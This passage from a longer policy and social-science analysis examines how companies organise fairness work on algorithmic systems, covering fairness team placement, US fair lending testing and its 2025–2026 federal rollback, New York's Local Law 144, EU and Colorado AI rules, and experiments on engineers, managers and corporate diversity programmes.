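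They also ran a more realistic search, training up to 100 models on public income data and choosing the one with the smallest gap on a separate set of records. On records not used to choose the model, the average gap still fell as the search grew longer, with no loss of usefulness. But longer searches were less likely to find the model with the smallest true gap. So the lender should confirm B's ratio of 0.81 on fresh applicants before the director gives up any accuracy for it.

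### Where the fairness team sits

Management also decides who does this work and whom they report to. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described people in responsible AI roles who worked across product groups, within them or closely with legal and policy staff. Each arrangement makes some of the director's powers easier to use and others harder.

A central team can share tools and lessons among products. Its budget does not depend on any one launch, so it can object to a launch without threatening its own targets. But it may learn about a model too late to change it, as the recommender engineers told Yan and colleagues.

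Staff embedded in a product team see the design early and can suggest another target or more data while changes are still easy to make. But they usually share a manager and goals with the people whose launch they may need to delay. Practitioners in this position told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in terms of standard product metrics, such as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers leave. Narrowing a gap between groups may not improve any of these.

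Legal departments often have the authority that fairness teams lack, and the recommender engineers valued the early, clear answers they got from them. But a lawyer's job is to protect the company, and a measured gap can become evidence against it. A fairness team that reports to the legal department might therefore find it easier to get a launch stopped, but it might struggle to get permission to run the test that would justify doing so.

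A company can have an analyst work every day with a product team, such as credit, while a central office sets her salary, decides her promotions and hears her objections. This would give her early access to the team's work without tying her career to the launch date, though product staff might share less with someone who reports elsewhere. None of these studies compared the fairness of products under different arrangements, so the case for any arrangement rests on people's accounts of their work.

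### Twitter in 2022 and Google in 2026

Senior management can also close a team or move it. In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed about half of its staff, including its machine learning ethics team. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on Rakova and colleagues' study, had led the team. In 2021, the team had published tests showing that Twitter's automatic photo cropping slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and the company had cut back its use of the software.

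The dismissals show how easily a fairness team can lose its influence, since no budget or reporting line protects a team that the company's owner decides to close. They do not show that Twitter's systems became less fair. To establish that, a researcher would need comparable tests of the same systems from before and after the dismissals. Engineers elsewhere in the company may have continued some of the work, and with half the staff gone, any later change would be hard to attribute to the loss of one team.

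According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to transfer about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from its research laboratory, DeepMind, to its global affairs organisation in early September 2026. The move would bring them closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some staff worried that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models.

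Google's own account was more reassuring. Helen King, the vice-president in charge of the team, said that its work would not change and that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind, according to the Russian news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026). She also said that publishing research would remain important. Google said it wanted to bring together teams working on safety and responsibility to give them more influence on models and products.

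Both sides could be right. King promised access and resources, which a team needs to test a model. The staff were also concerned about independence, which affects whether a team can report an unwelcome result. A team may have access and resources and still hesitate to publish a finding that would embarrass the colleagues who represent the company to governments. A senior executive outside the laboratory may be freer to object to a launch than someone whose superiors are building the model.

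Google's earlier reorganisations suggest that the company has no settled view of where this work belongs. At the start of 2024, its main internal AI ethics reviewers belonged to the compliance office within global affairs, as OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports. They had lost their leader, and Google was restructuring the team. That April, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", and putting more testing staff in a central trust and safety team. The 2026 transfer took people out of DeepMind again, and Google presented all three changes as improvements.

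The transfer is even weaker evidence about fairness than the Twitter dismissals. The team's reported work included testing whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studying how chatbots affect users psychologically. News reports did not mention comparisons between groups of people. Engineers told Fortune that DeepMind was also losing its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and some of its independence from the rest of Google (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). If Google's products later treated some groups worse, the transfer would be only one of several possible causes.

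Google could make the effect of the transfer easier to judge by recording how early the team sees each model, how often its findings delay or change a release, and whether managers approve the extra tests it requests. If those measures held steady after the transfer, King's assurances would look sound. To learn about fairness, Google would also have to measure the gaps between groups in its released products.

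## What changes when the law puts the duty on the organisation

Most of the companies described so far could choose whether to test a model for unfairness, but US lenders have had less choice. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it in any kind of lending. Lenders have used statistical scoring for most of the time since, so their compliance departments probably run the oldest fairness programmes anywhere. Researchers had hardly studied these programmes before Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people who built, ran, supplied or inspected them.

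The researchers approached more than 100 people, and those who agreed to talk came from dozens of organisations. None worked for a small lender or a state regulator. People also have reasons to describe their employer's legal compliance favourably. The study is therefore best read as an account of how larger lenders organised this work before the federal government began to change the rules in 2025.

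### Treatment, impact and inspection

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means basing a decision about somebody on a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. An example is a lender demanding a higher credit score from women than from men.

*Disparate impact*, which Massachusetts alleged against Earnest, can arise from a rule that mentions no protected characteristic. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has held their job for less than two years, and this excludes 30% of women and 20% of men. The lender could try to justify the rule by business need, but this would be harder if another rule avoided as many defaults and excluded fewer women.

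Lending law is unusual mainly in how regulators enforce it. In employment, a worker who suspects discrimination complains to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates and then either sues or leaves the worker to sue. The agency rarely acts without a complaint. This works when a manager insults somebody, but an applicant rejected by a model seldom knows how it scored anyone else, and so may have no reason to complain.

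Financial regulators can investigate complaints too, but they also have powers of *supervision*, which let them inspect firms routinely without waiting for a complaint. Examiners visit a lender, look for evidence of discrimination and tell it to correct any weakness in its programme. If it does not, the regulator can begin formal proceedings.

### A credit model's route to approval

Most lenders in the study followed roughly the same sequence of steps. Staff first gave each new model a risk rating. Models that approve loans or set their price got the closest scrutiny, and those with little effect on customers got less.

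Reviewers next checked the model's inputs, mainly to prevent disparate treatment. They asked whether each input had an intuitive connection with repaying a loan, and whether it was so closely correlated with race or sex that it could stand in for them. A former regulator had seen lenders sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Developers could use green inputs freely, had to get further analysis of yellow ones, and could not use red ones.

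High-risk models then went through a test for disparate impact, for which the lender needed to know applicants' race. Outside mortgages it usually did not, so it estimated race from surname and address. The standard method has the forbidding name of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. In simplified form, it uses this relation, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

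Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. When the lender compares approval rates, it can count this applicant as 0.57 of a Black applicant and 0.43 of a white one. Such estimates are unreliable for any one person but can be useful across many thousands.

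The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described the method in a 2014 paper, and lenders took this as a sign that regulators would accept its use. The method made routine testing possible, but it also gave lenders a reason not to ask people their race. The law allows lenders to ask, but those who do must then test for discrimination. Lenders had no similar method for most other characteristics, such as disability.

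Lenders used these estimates to calculate measures such as the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If the averages are 670 and 640 and the spread is 60, the standardised mean difference is 0.5.

A lawyer described a different test, in which their institution compared the default rates a model predicted for each group with past rates, and rated the model low-risk if it did not make the disparity worse. This test is easy to pass. If 12% of a group defaulted in the past, a model that gave every member of the group a 12% risk would match the past rate exactly. A lender that refused everyone above 10% would then turn away the whole group, including the 88% who would have repaid.

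When a test showed a disparity, many lenders searched for a less discriminatory algorithm. Most used *drop-one analysis*, in which staff remove one input, retrain the model, measure the disparity again, and repeat this for each input. A few trained thousands of candidate models with different designs and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

Drop-one analysis works tolerably when each input has a separate effect, but it can fail when several inputs carry the same information. Suppose a model uses both the average house price and the average income in an applicant's postcode, and either is enough to reproduce most of the gap between groups. If either is removed, the model relies more on the other and the gap barely changes. Only removing both would narrow the gap, but drop-one analysis never removes two inputs at once. With 50 inputs, it requires testing 50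 models, while testing the removal of every pair would require 1,225 more. One participant with experience as both an engineer and a regulator called drop-one analysis an old method that no longer works.

The lender's business side made the final decision. If the lender planned to use a model with a disparity, staff often prepared a memo for regulators listing the model's inputs, performance, test results and any viable alternatives, with the reasons for rejecting them.

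### What lenders did because examiners were coming

Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by these laws described a designated fair lending unit. Almost all of them believed that regulators expected them to test their models, and they had procedures for doing so. In the technology industry, by contrast, many fairness advocates were volunteers, and the recommender engineers could decide whether to act on a fairness team's advice.

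Participants attributed the work mainly to regulation. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". When a regulator announced a settlement with another lender, fair lending staff would tell colleagues that their own standards had to rise.

The same lawyer's institution spent more time worrying about regulators than about lawsuits because it went "through fair lending exams all the time". It searched for alternatives and documented the searches largely to avoid an unpleasant examination. This makes sense, since a lawsuit may never come, or may come years later, while the next examination is already scheduled.

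The law protects characteristics besides race and sex, including age, but one engineer said lenders had little interest in testing for discrimination based on the others because regulators seemed satisfied with tests for race and sex.

This is better evidence of an organisational cause than most interview studies offer. Regulators, vendors, lawyers and engineers gave similar explanations, and the lenders did the work whether or not they had enthusiastic volunteers. One vendor saw no regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers would do it only if the law required it. But testing is also easier for lenders than for technology companies, because lenders have long records of who repaid and a fairly clear decision to examine. The study also did not measure whether lenders with stronger programmes approved applicants more fairly.

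### Executives who may overrule the fairness unit

A fair lending unit could find a disparity and a good alternative model and still be overruled. An engineer explained that the unit was "a legal advisor", and that an executive could ignore its advice and accept the legal risk of the original model. A lawyer at another lender did not think the law required anyone to make unprofitable decisions.

Most disputes were about how much performance the lender would give up for fairness. Few lenders had a fixed rule, so staff responsible for the model's accuracy had to negotiate with staff responsible for fairness. One vendor called the question "the source of half of my misery in life". Modellers had told the vendor that a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, was meaningful. A former regulator had seen several companies that tolerated no loss of performance. Such a company would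 reject model B from the previous section because its AUC was 0.6% lower than model A's.

Some participants saw a double standard. A model's accuracy usually declines after release as customers and the economy change, and lenders may let it fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. One vendor asked why a loss too small to matter for the safety of the business should matter when the purpose was to reduce discrimination. Lenders can partly answer this by saying that gradual decline is hard to prevent, whereas choosing a less accurate model is deliberate. But anyone who says that a 0.6% loss would seriously harm the business still needs to explain why the lender accepts a larger loss as the model ages.

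Several participants wanted the CFPB to publish an acceptable figure. This would settle many arguments and help fair lending staff at the strictest companies. But the figure could also become a ceiling. If the CFPB set it at 1%, a lender that had willingly accepted 2% might stop doing so.

### Builders who may not see the test

Many lenders kept the people who built models apart from the people who tested them for discrimination. Banks call the builders the *first line of defence* and the testers the *second line*. Often only the testers could see applicants' estimated race, and some lenders did not show the builders the test results.

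The separation was meant to prevent disparate treatment. If developers never saw data on race, nobody could accuse them of putting race into the model. The separation also gave testers some independence from people who wanted to launch the model.

Separating the testers from the developers made repairs slow, however. Suppose the testers find that a model refuses too many good borrowers from one group. They tell the developers to change the model but cannot say which group is affected or how large the gap is. The developers remove an input and send the model back, and the testers find that the gap has grown. One engineer described this sort of "back and forth". Another wanted developers to consider fairness while building the model, but took a long time to persuade the testers even to talk and eventually left, partly for that reason.

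Some lenders were trying to relax the separation. At one, developers could use an automatic tool that estimated a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limited how often they could use it, because a developer who ran it 150 times could adjust the model after each result and in effect work out the hidden data. Other lenders let developers test for disparate impact only after they had built the best model they could, so that the two tasks stayed separate within one team.

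Lenders also avoided many correction methods from the research literature because these use data on race or sex during training, which lenders feared would count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree that the law rules out all of these methods. But lenders have to judge what a court or examiner might think, and several would not try a new method until a regulator approved it. Others worked within the existing rules. One engineer's firm used demographic data only to compare models after training, and its lawyers were satisfied with this. Another engineer had used a method in which one network is trained to detect bias in the output of a second, and found it far more effective than drop-one analysis.

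### Searching for a model or preparing a defence

Regulators told lenders to test and search but gave them little detail about how. One participant had hardly seen two institutions do it the same way. This freedom allowed the more ambitious lenders to experiment and others to do very little.

At one extreme, an engineer's firm set a budget for training alternative models and explored as many possible designs as the budget allowed. At the other, a lawyer's firm often did not test conventional models. If a model used ordinary credit data, the firm expected to be able to justify any disparity as common practice, and the lawyer was unsure what the firm would change in response to a test.

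Many lenders fell between these two, and some of their work served mainly to prepare a defence. One participant saw a large gap between showing a regulator that a firm was trying and wanting to find a better model. Previous research on how employers responded to civil rights and privacy law also found that visible compliance tended to replace real change, a form of the decoupling described earlier. Since the law requires a business justification for a disparity rather than the removal of every disparity, a memo that provides the justification may satisfy it completely.

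When the law imposed a duty, participants still relied on persuasion to get more than the minimum. One lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

### The federal retreat since 2025

Fair lending staff got much of their influence from supervision, which a new administration could quickly withdraw. The CFPB first said in a memo that it would not examine lenders for bias "based solely on statistical evidence". Disparate impact is a statistical finding, so the memo effectively ended inspections for it. An executive order in 2025 then suggested that liability for disparate impact was unconstitutional.

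The written rules changed later. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and on 22 April 2026 it adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. For the first time in nearly 50 years, the official position was that the Act does not create liability for disparate impact.

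The CFPB was already following the rule's approach when it took effect on 21 July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency had told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A model trained on past records can produce a large gap between groups without anyone intending it, so examiners who look only for intent will probably miss most of the problems that fair lending units were testing for.

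Courts could still reverse the change. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community lenders and developers sued in the federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule. Past court readings of the Act support the plaintiffs, and an agency cannot change the Act itself by issuing a rule.

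The CFPB's own survival has also been in question. In September, Berry (2026) reported in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* that a third federal judge had ruled the attempt unlawful. These rulings protect the agency's funding but do not oblige it to resume the old inspections.

Lenders still have some reason to test. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advised them in the spring to keep analysing disparate impact because they could still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Fourteen state attorneys general promised in guidance issued on 17 September 2026 to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest shows that a state can get a lender to change its model and its governance.

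State rules are also being challenged. New Jersey's took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry group, sued to stop them in September 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* that the association's lawyers called them the most aggressive in the country. The association argues that lenders can escape liability only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). The same perceived conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact led banks to keep test results from their developers.

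Nobody has yet published a study of how fair lending units have fared since the retreat, but the interviews give reason to expect a decline. Staff who won arguments by pointing to the next examination can no longer do so, and although lawsuits are still possible, they were the lesser worry. The fear that test results could become evidence in a lawsuit may also weigh more heavily when no federal examiner expects a test. But a large lender with customers in many states may find it simpler to keep one programme than to dismantle it and perhaps rebuild it after the next election.

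### Local Law 144 and the published audit

New York City took a different approach to hiring, relying mainly on making employers publish information. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties for employers. They must have an independent auditor test any AI hiring tool they use every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. They must post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool, what it assesses, and how to ask for an alternative process or an accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

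The auditor's main figures are impact ratios, the hiring equivalent of the ratio that lenders use. None of the three duties requires the employer to look for a better tool or stop using this one, however low the ratios are. A rejected candidate might use the figures in a discrimination claim under other laws, if the employer publishes them and the candidate finds them.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how often that happens. They had 155 student investigators check whether 391 employers complied with the law and how easily an ordinary job applicant could use the information. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

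These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs, because it applies only when a tool replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20% can argue that the law does not apply. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, has an exempt tool or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

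An employer whose audit produces embarrassing results can reconsider how much weight it gives to the tool and conclude that it need not publish the results. The published reports may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

Better enforcement could help, but for two years the city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review covering July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints, but when state auditors phoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own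 enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Relying on complaints is a particularly weak way to enforce this law. A candidate who sees no notice has no reason to suspect that a tool was used, and so no reason to complain. An employer that ignores all three duties may be less likely to attract attention than one that publishes a flawed report.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a commissioner who favours aggressive enforcement. If officials begin asking employers to demonstrate their tools, Local Law 144 will become more like supervision, although an employer with a poor ratio could still comply by publishing it.

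### Europe, Colorado and ISO

A third kind of duty concerns how a firm manages its AI systems. Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a *quality management system*. High-risk AI includes many tools for hiring and assessing people's credit. A provider is, broadly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. It must have written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. It must also plan its resources and set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

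A provider that has to write down who is responsible for testing, as Article 17 requires, will find it harder to leave the job to a volunteer. But the article does not set an acceptable gap between groups, and it lets a provider scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation. Banks can meet most of the requirements through the internal governance rules that already apply to them. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

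Colorado's 2024 AI law went further on discrimination. It required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*, and it required users to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory risk programme, which were the most demanding of these state duties and never took effect. It relies more on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review.

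ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is voluntary unless a customer or contract requires it. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, provides resources, audits itself and has senior management review the results. An outside body can certify this management system, but two certified lenders could still release models with very different gaps between groups.

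### What each duty makes a firm do

The three approaches leave different work on a manager's desk:

| | Inspection | Disclosure | Management system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | US fair lending before 2025 | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Article 17, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| What the firm prepares | Test results, records of searches, reasons for its choices | An annual audit summary and notices to candidates | Written procedures, assigned roles, internal reviews |
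| Who checks | Examiners with access to the firm's records | Applicants, journalists and city officials | Regulators or certifiers, depending on the scheme |
| How a firm can comply and leave a gap | Justify the gap to the examiner | Publish the gap | Follow a procedure that permits the gap |

Suppose a lender trains 20 alternative models, finds none that is fairer and reports that it searched. An examiner who sees the records can ask why it stopped at 20 and whether it tried changing the inputs. Someone reading a published ratio would not learn that the lender had searched. A certifier could check that the lender had a search procedure and followed it, but would pass the lender if the procedure required only 20 models.

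Inspection gets closest to the decisions that affect applicants, but it depends on what examiners choose to ask. Its confidentiality encourages lenders to speak frankly, but it also kept researchers and the public from learning what these programmes did, so outsiders could not easily judge what was lost when the inspections ended. Disclosure allows a researcher or a lawyer to consult an audit even if the city loses interest, but only if the employer published it.

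A law could combine these duties by requiring a lender to keep a written search procedure, show its records to an examiner and publish its approval ratios each year. The procedure would give the fairness unit a budget and a role in the decision, and the examiner could challenge a search that stopped too soon. If a later government told its examiners to stop asking for the records, outsiders could still use the annual ratios to see whether the gap was widening.

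## Whether organisational support produces fairer systems

Lenders who expected an inspection tested their models far more than technology companies did, but nobody measured whether they treated applicants more fairly as a result. Most research on organisations and fairness has the same limitation, because it records what staff do and what gets in their way rather than whether organisational support makes the systems they release fairer. A few studies come closer to testing this, and their results are more mixed than one would expect from the interviews.

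### What 161 studies can establish

For their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues read 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants each. Another common method was the survey, used in 28 studies, and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work (contextual inquiry), and only two ran controlled experiments.

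More than 120 of the studies reported that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products. The studies cover many employers, professions and years, which is good evidence that practitioners face the barriers they describe. But this does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect fairness, because researchers often recruited from similar places (130 studies included people in the United States and only nine included people in Asia) and many asked similar questions.

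Interviews are much weaker evidence about the size of an effect. An engineer is well placed to know that she had no time to test for bias, but she can't know what the test would have found, whether she could have fixed it, or whether her manager would have released the corrected model. If two companies doubled the time for fairness work, the average gap in false negative rates might fall from ten percentage points to nine at one and from ten to four at the other, even if engineers at both had given the same answers in interviews beforehand.

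Comparing companies can also mislead us about whether fairness teams work. A company with a large fairness team may also have better data, which would make the team look more effective than it is. The team could instead look ineffective if the company set it up because its products were unusually unfair.

The review by Deng and colleagues included only studies that involved practitioners. Its 161 studies would therefore not include an audit that compared the models released by well-supported and poorly supported teams without speaking to anyone.

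### From improvised to routine testing

In studies from before 2023, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had tested one often started after a public complaint or because one person insisted, and some came across biases by accident. From 2023 onwards, Deng and colleagues find more companies with dedicated fairness staff, established testing procedures and review boards. More practitioners use fairness toolkits, which earlier interviewees had often not heard of. Some practitioners' formal performance targets now include documenting their models' evaluations.

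Part of this trend could have arisen because most of the studies had different participants. The review cites one study that avoids this problem, in which the same 26 practitioners gave interviews in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

The shortages of staff, time and money described earlier have persisted since the change, and so has a lack of knowledge. More than 120 studies, early and recent, found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. More than 100 studies found that guidance was too abstract to apply to a particular product.

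Companies have added staff and procedures for fairness, but the procedures sometimes produce misleading reassurance. The growth of formal practice would support the claim that organisational support produces fairer systems if gaps between groups had shrunk along with it, but Deng and colleagues describe a change in what people do at work, not in those gaps.

### Four hundred engineers and one prediction task

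An experiment that randomly assigns support can separate its effect from other differences between teams. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports one with around 400 machine learning engineers. About four-fifths were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience.

Every engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the sort of personal details found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's real score and could measure each program's errors. The researchers also tested the programs on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

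The researchers assigned engineers at random to four groups:

| Training data | Extra help | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None | Comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours worked |
| Unrepresentative | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mostly not through less bias |
| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting the sample | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

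According to the preregistered plan for *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the unrepresentative data had a realistic selection bias against women. Rewards were also to vary within each group, with students facing one of two randomly assigned pass marks and able to earn one of two amounts of extra credit for the same gain in accuracy.

Poor training data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an hour's work achieves more when the data are good, so engineers have more reason to work longer.

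The reminder's effect is easy to misread. A model's average squared error is the sum of two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

*Bias* here is the average error in one direction, and *variance* is the scatter around that average. Suppose a program underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average, with a variance of 400. Its mean squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the variance falls to 225, the error drops to 325, an improvement of 35%, but the program still underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average. The reminders in the experiment worked mainly by reducing variance. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) cites the experiment as showing that reminders are among the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness, but the result better supports a claim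 about accuracy.

The engineers who received the guide did worse overall than those who got only the reminder, because most did not follow the guide's advice. The researchers did not find that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. However, men's prediction errors tended to resemble one another, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. A company could not expect to make up for bad data by handing out instructions or hiring different engineers.

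Companies pay for data, so the experiment supports the part of the causal claim about resources. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers graded everyone on a representative sample, so an engineer who removed a bias got a better mark. If a company's test data has the same bias as its training data, extra effort could go into reproducing that bias more accurately. The engineers also worked alone, with no launch date and no manager to persuade, so the experiment cannot show what management support adds.

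It dates from 2019, when engineers wrote this kind of program largely by hand. An AI coding agent might apply a technical guide that a busy student would ignore, but the agent would still need representative data. The more recent experiment with "sticky stories" did not test the fairness of anything that staff built.

### Managers who read about bias

In January 2020, Cowgill and colleagues surveyed two groups of about 500 American adults with management experience. Each person read two short business cases and advised whether to adopt an algorithm. In one, a technology company was considering software to select engineers, and 71% of the people the software recommended were men. In the other, a bank's software charged Black and Latino borrowers slightly higher interest than white ones.

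The researchers took both figures from real studies in which the existing process had produced larger disparities than the algorithm. They showed this comparison to a random third of participants, let another third click to see it, and did not mention it to the rest.

Some people in the first group also read one of two published essays before advising on their second case. One argued that nobody can fully remove bias from AI, and the other that algorithms, though biased, may be less biased than people. Compared with reading nothing, the first essay lowered support for the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations. On a bell curve, this would move an average manager down to about the 39th percentile. The second essay raised support by 0.19 standard deviations, though the evidence for that effect is weaker.

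Seeing the comparison with the existing process raised managers' support for the algorithm by about 0.65 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of either essay. Imagining six months of engineering work on the disparity raised support by 0.27, roughly enough to cancel the effect of the pessimistic essay.

Managers who had read that essay also tended to expect more lawsuits and bad publicity. Cowgill and colleagues note that human decisions are harder to audit, so a company that abandons an algorithm may reduce its legal risk without reducing the disparity. A well-meaning manager may leave applicants worse off, as the lender's committee does when it blocks a new model and keeps a less fair one.

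The second group read an expert's report on the algorithm. Managers were less likely to recommend adoption after a critical report by a physicist who repeated each point in mathematical notation than after one by a sociologist who used only words, even though the notation added no new argument. Fairness staff who persuade colleagues with numbers may sometimes succeed because of how the numbers look.

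The cases were hypothetical and presented on a survey website, and participants risked nothing by giving advice. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch might react differently to the same essay.

### What happened when companies made diversity somebody's job

Neither experiment tested the effect of giving one person or committee responsibility for fairness, but research on an older problem did. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined whether corporate programmes brought more women and Black people into management. US law requires larger private employers to report the sex and race of their workforce every year. The researchers matched these reports with a survey of when 708 workplaces had adopted any of seven programmes between 1971 and 2002.

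In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each group:

log(p / (1 − p)) = workplace effect + year effect + β × programme + other factors

Here p is the group's share of management jobs a year later, and p / (1 − p) is the *odds* that a manager belongs to the group. The workplace effect accounts for whatever stays the same about a workplace, such as its industry, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected every workplace. The method therefore compares each workplace with its own past, after allowing for the general trend. For diversity committees and Black women, β was 0.242. Since e^0.242 is 1.27, the odds that a manager was a Black woman rose by 27%.

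The next table gives each group's average share of management jobs when employers adopted a programme, followed by the estimated share with the programme in place:

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | No clear change | 2.4% → 2.5% |
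| Mentoring | No clear change | 1.7% → 2.1% | No clear change |
| Networking | 19.3% → 20.6% | No clear change | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | No clear change | 2.4% → 2.2% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | 1.7% → 1.6% | No clear change |

Committees and full-time staff were the only programmes followed by gains for all three groups. The gains were large relative to the starting point but small in absolute terms. A committee was associated with about four more Black women in every 1,000 managers.

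Training for managers did not work by itself, which Kalev and colleagues explain by decoupling. When a goal is everyone's job, managers with production targets put it off, but a specialist has a reason to keep checking. Kalev gave the Stanford Social Innovation Review the example of a law firm with few women, where a committee or staff member would probably notice that senior lawyers kept overlooking women for the best cases. The committee or staff member could then show the firm's leaders the disparity and help set targets for sharing out the cases.

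Assigned responsibility also seemed to make the other programmes work better. White women made gains after training in workplaces that had a committee, diversity staff or an affirmative action plan, but not in workplaces with none of these. Outside pressure also mattered, as the odds rose after a discrimination lawsuit by about 15% for white women and by 3% to 5% for Black women and Black men.

Companies chose whether to adopt these programmes, and the method cannot allow for everything else that changed at the same time. A new chief executive who wants more women in management may set up a committee and also promote more women, and the committee's estimated effect would then include the effect of her promotions.

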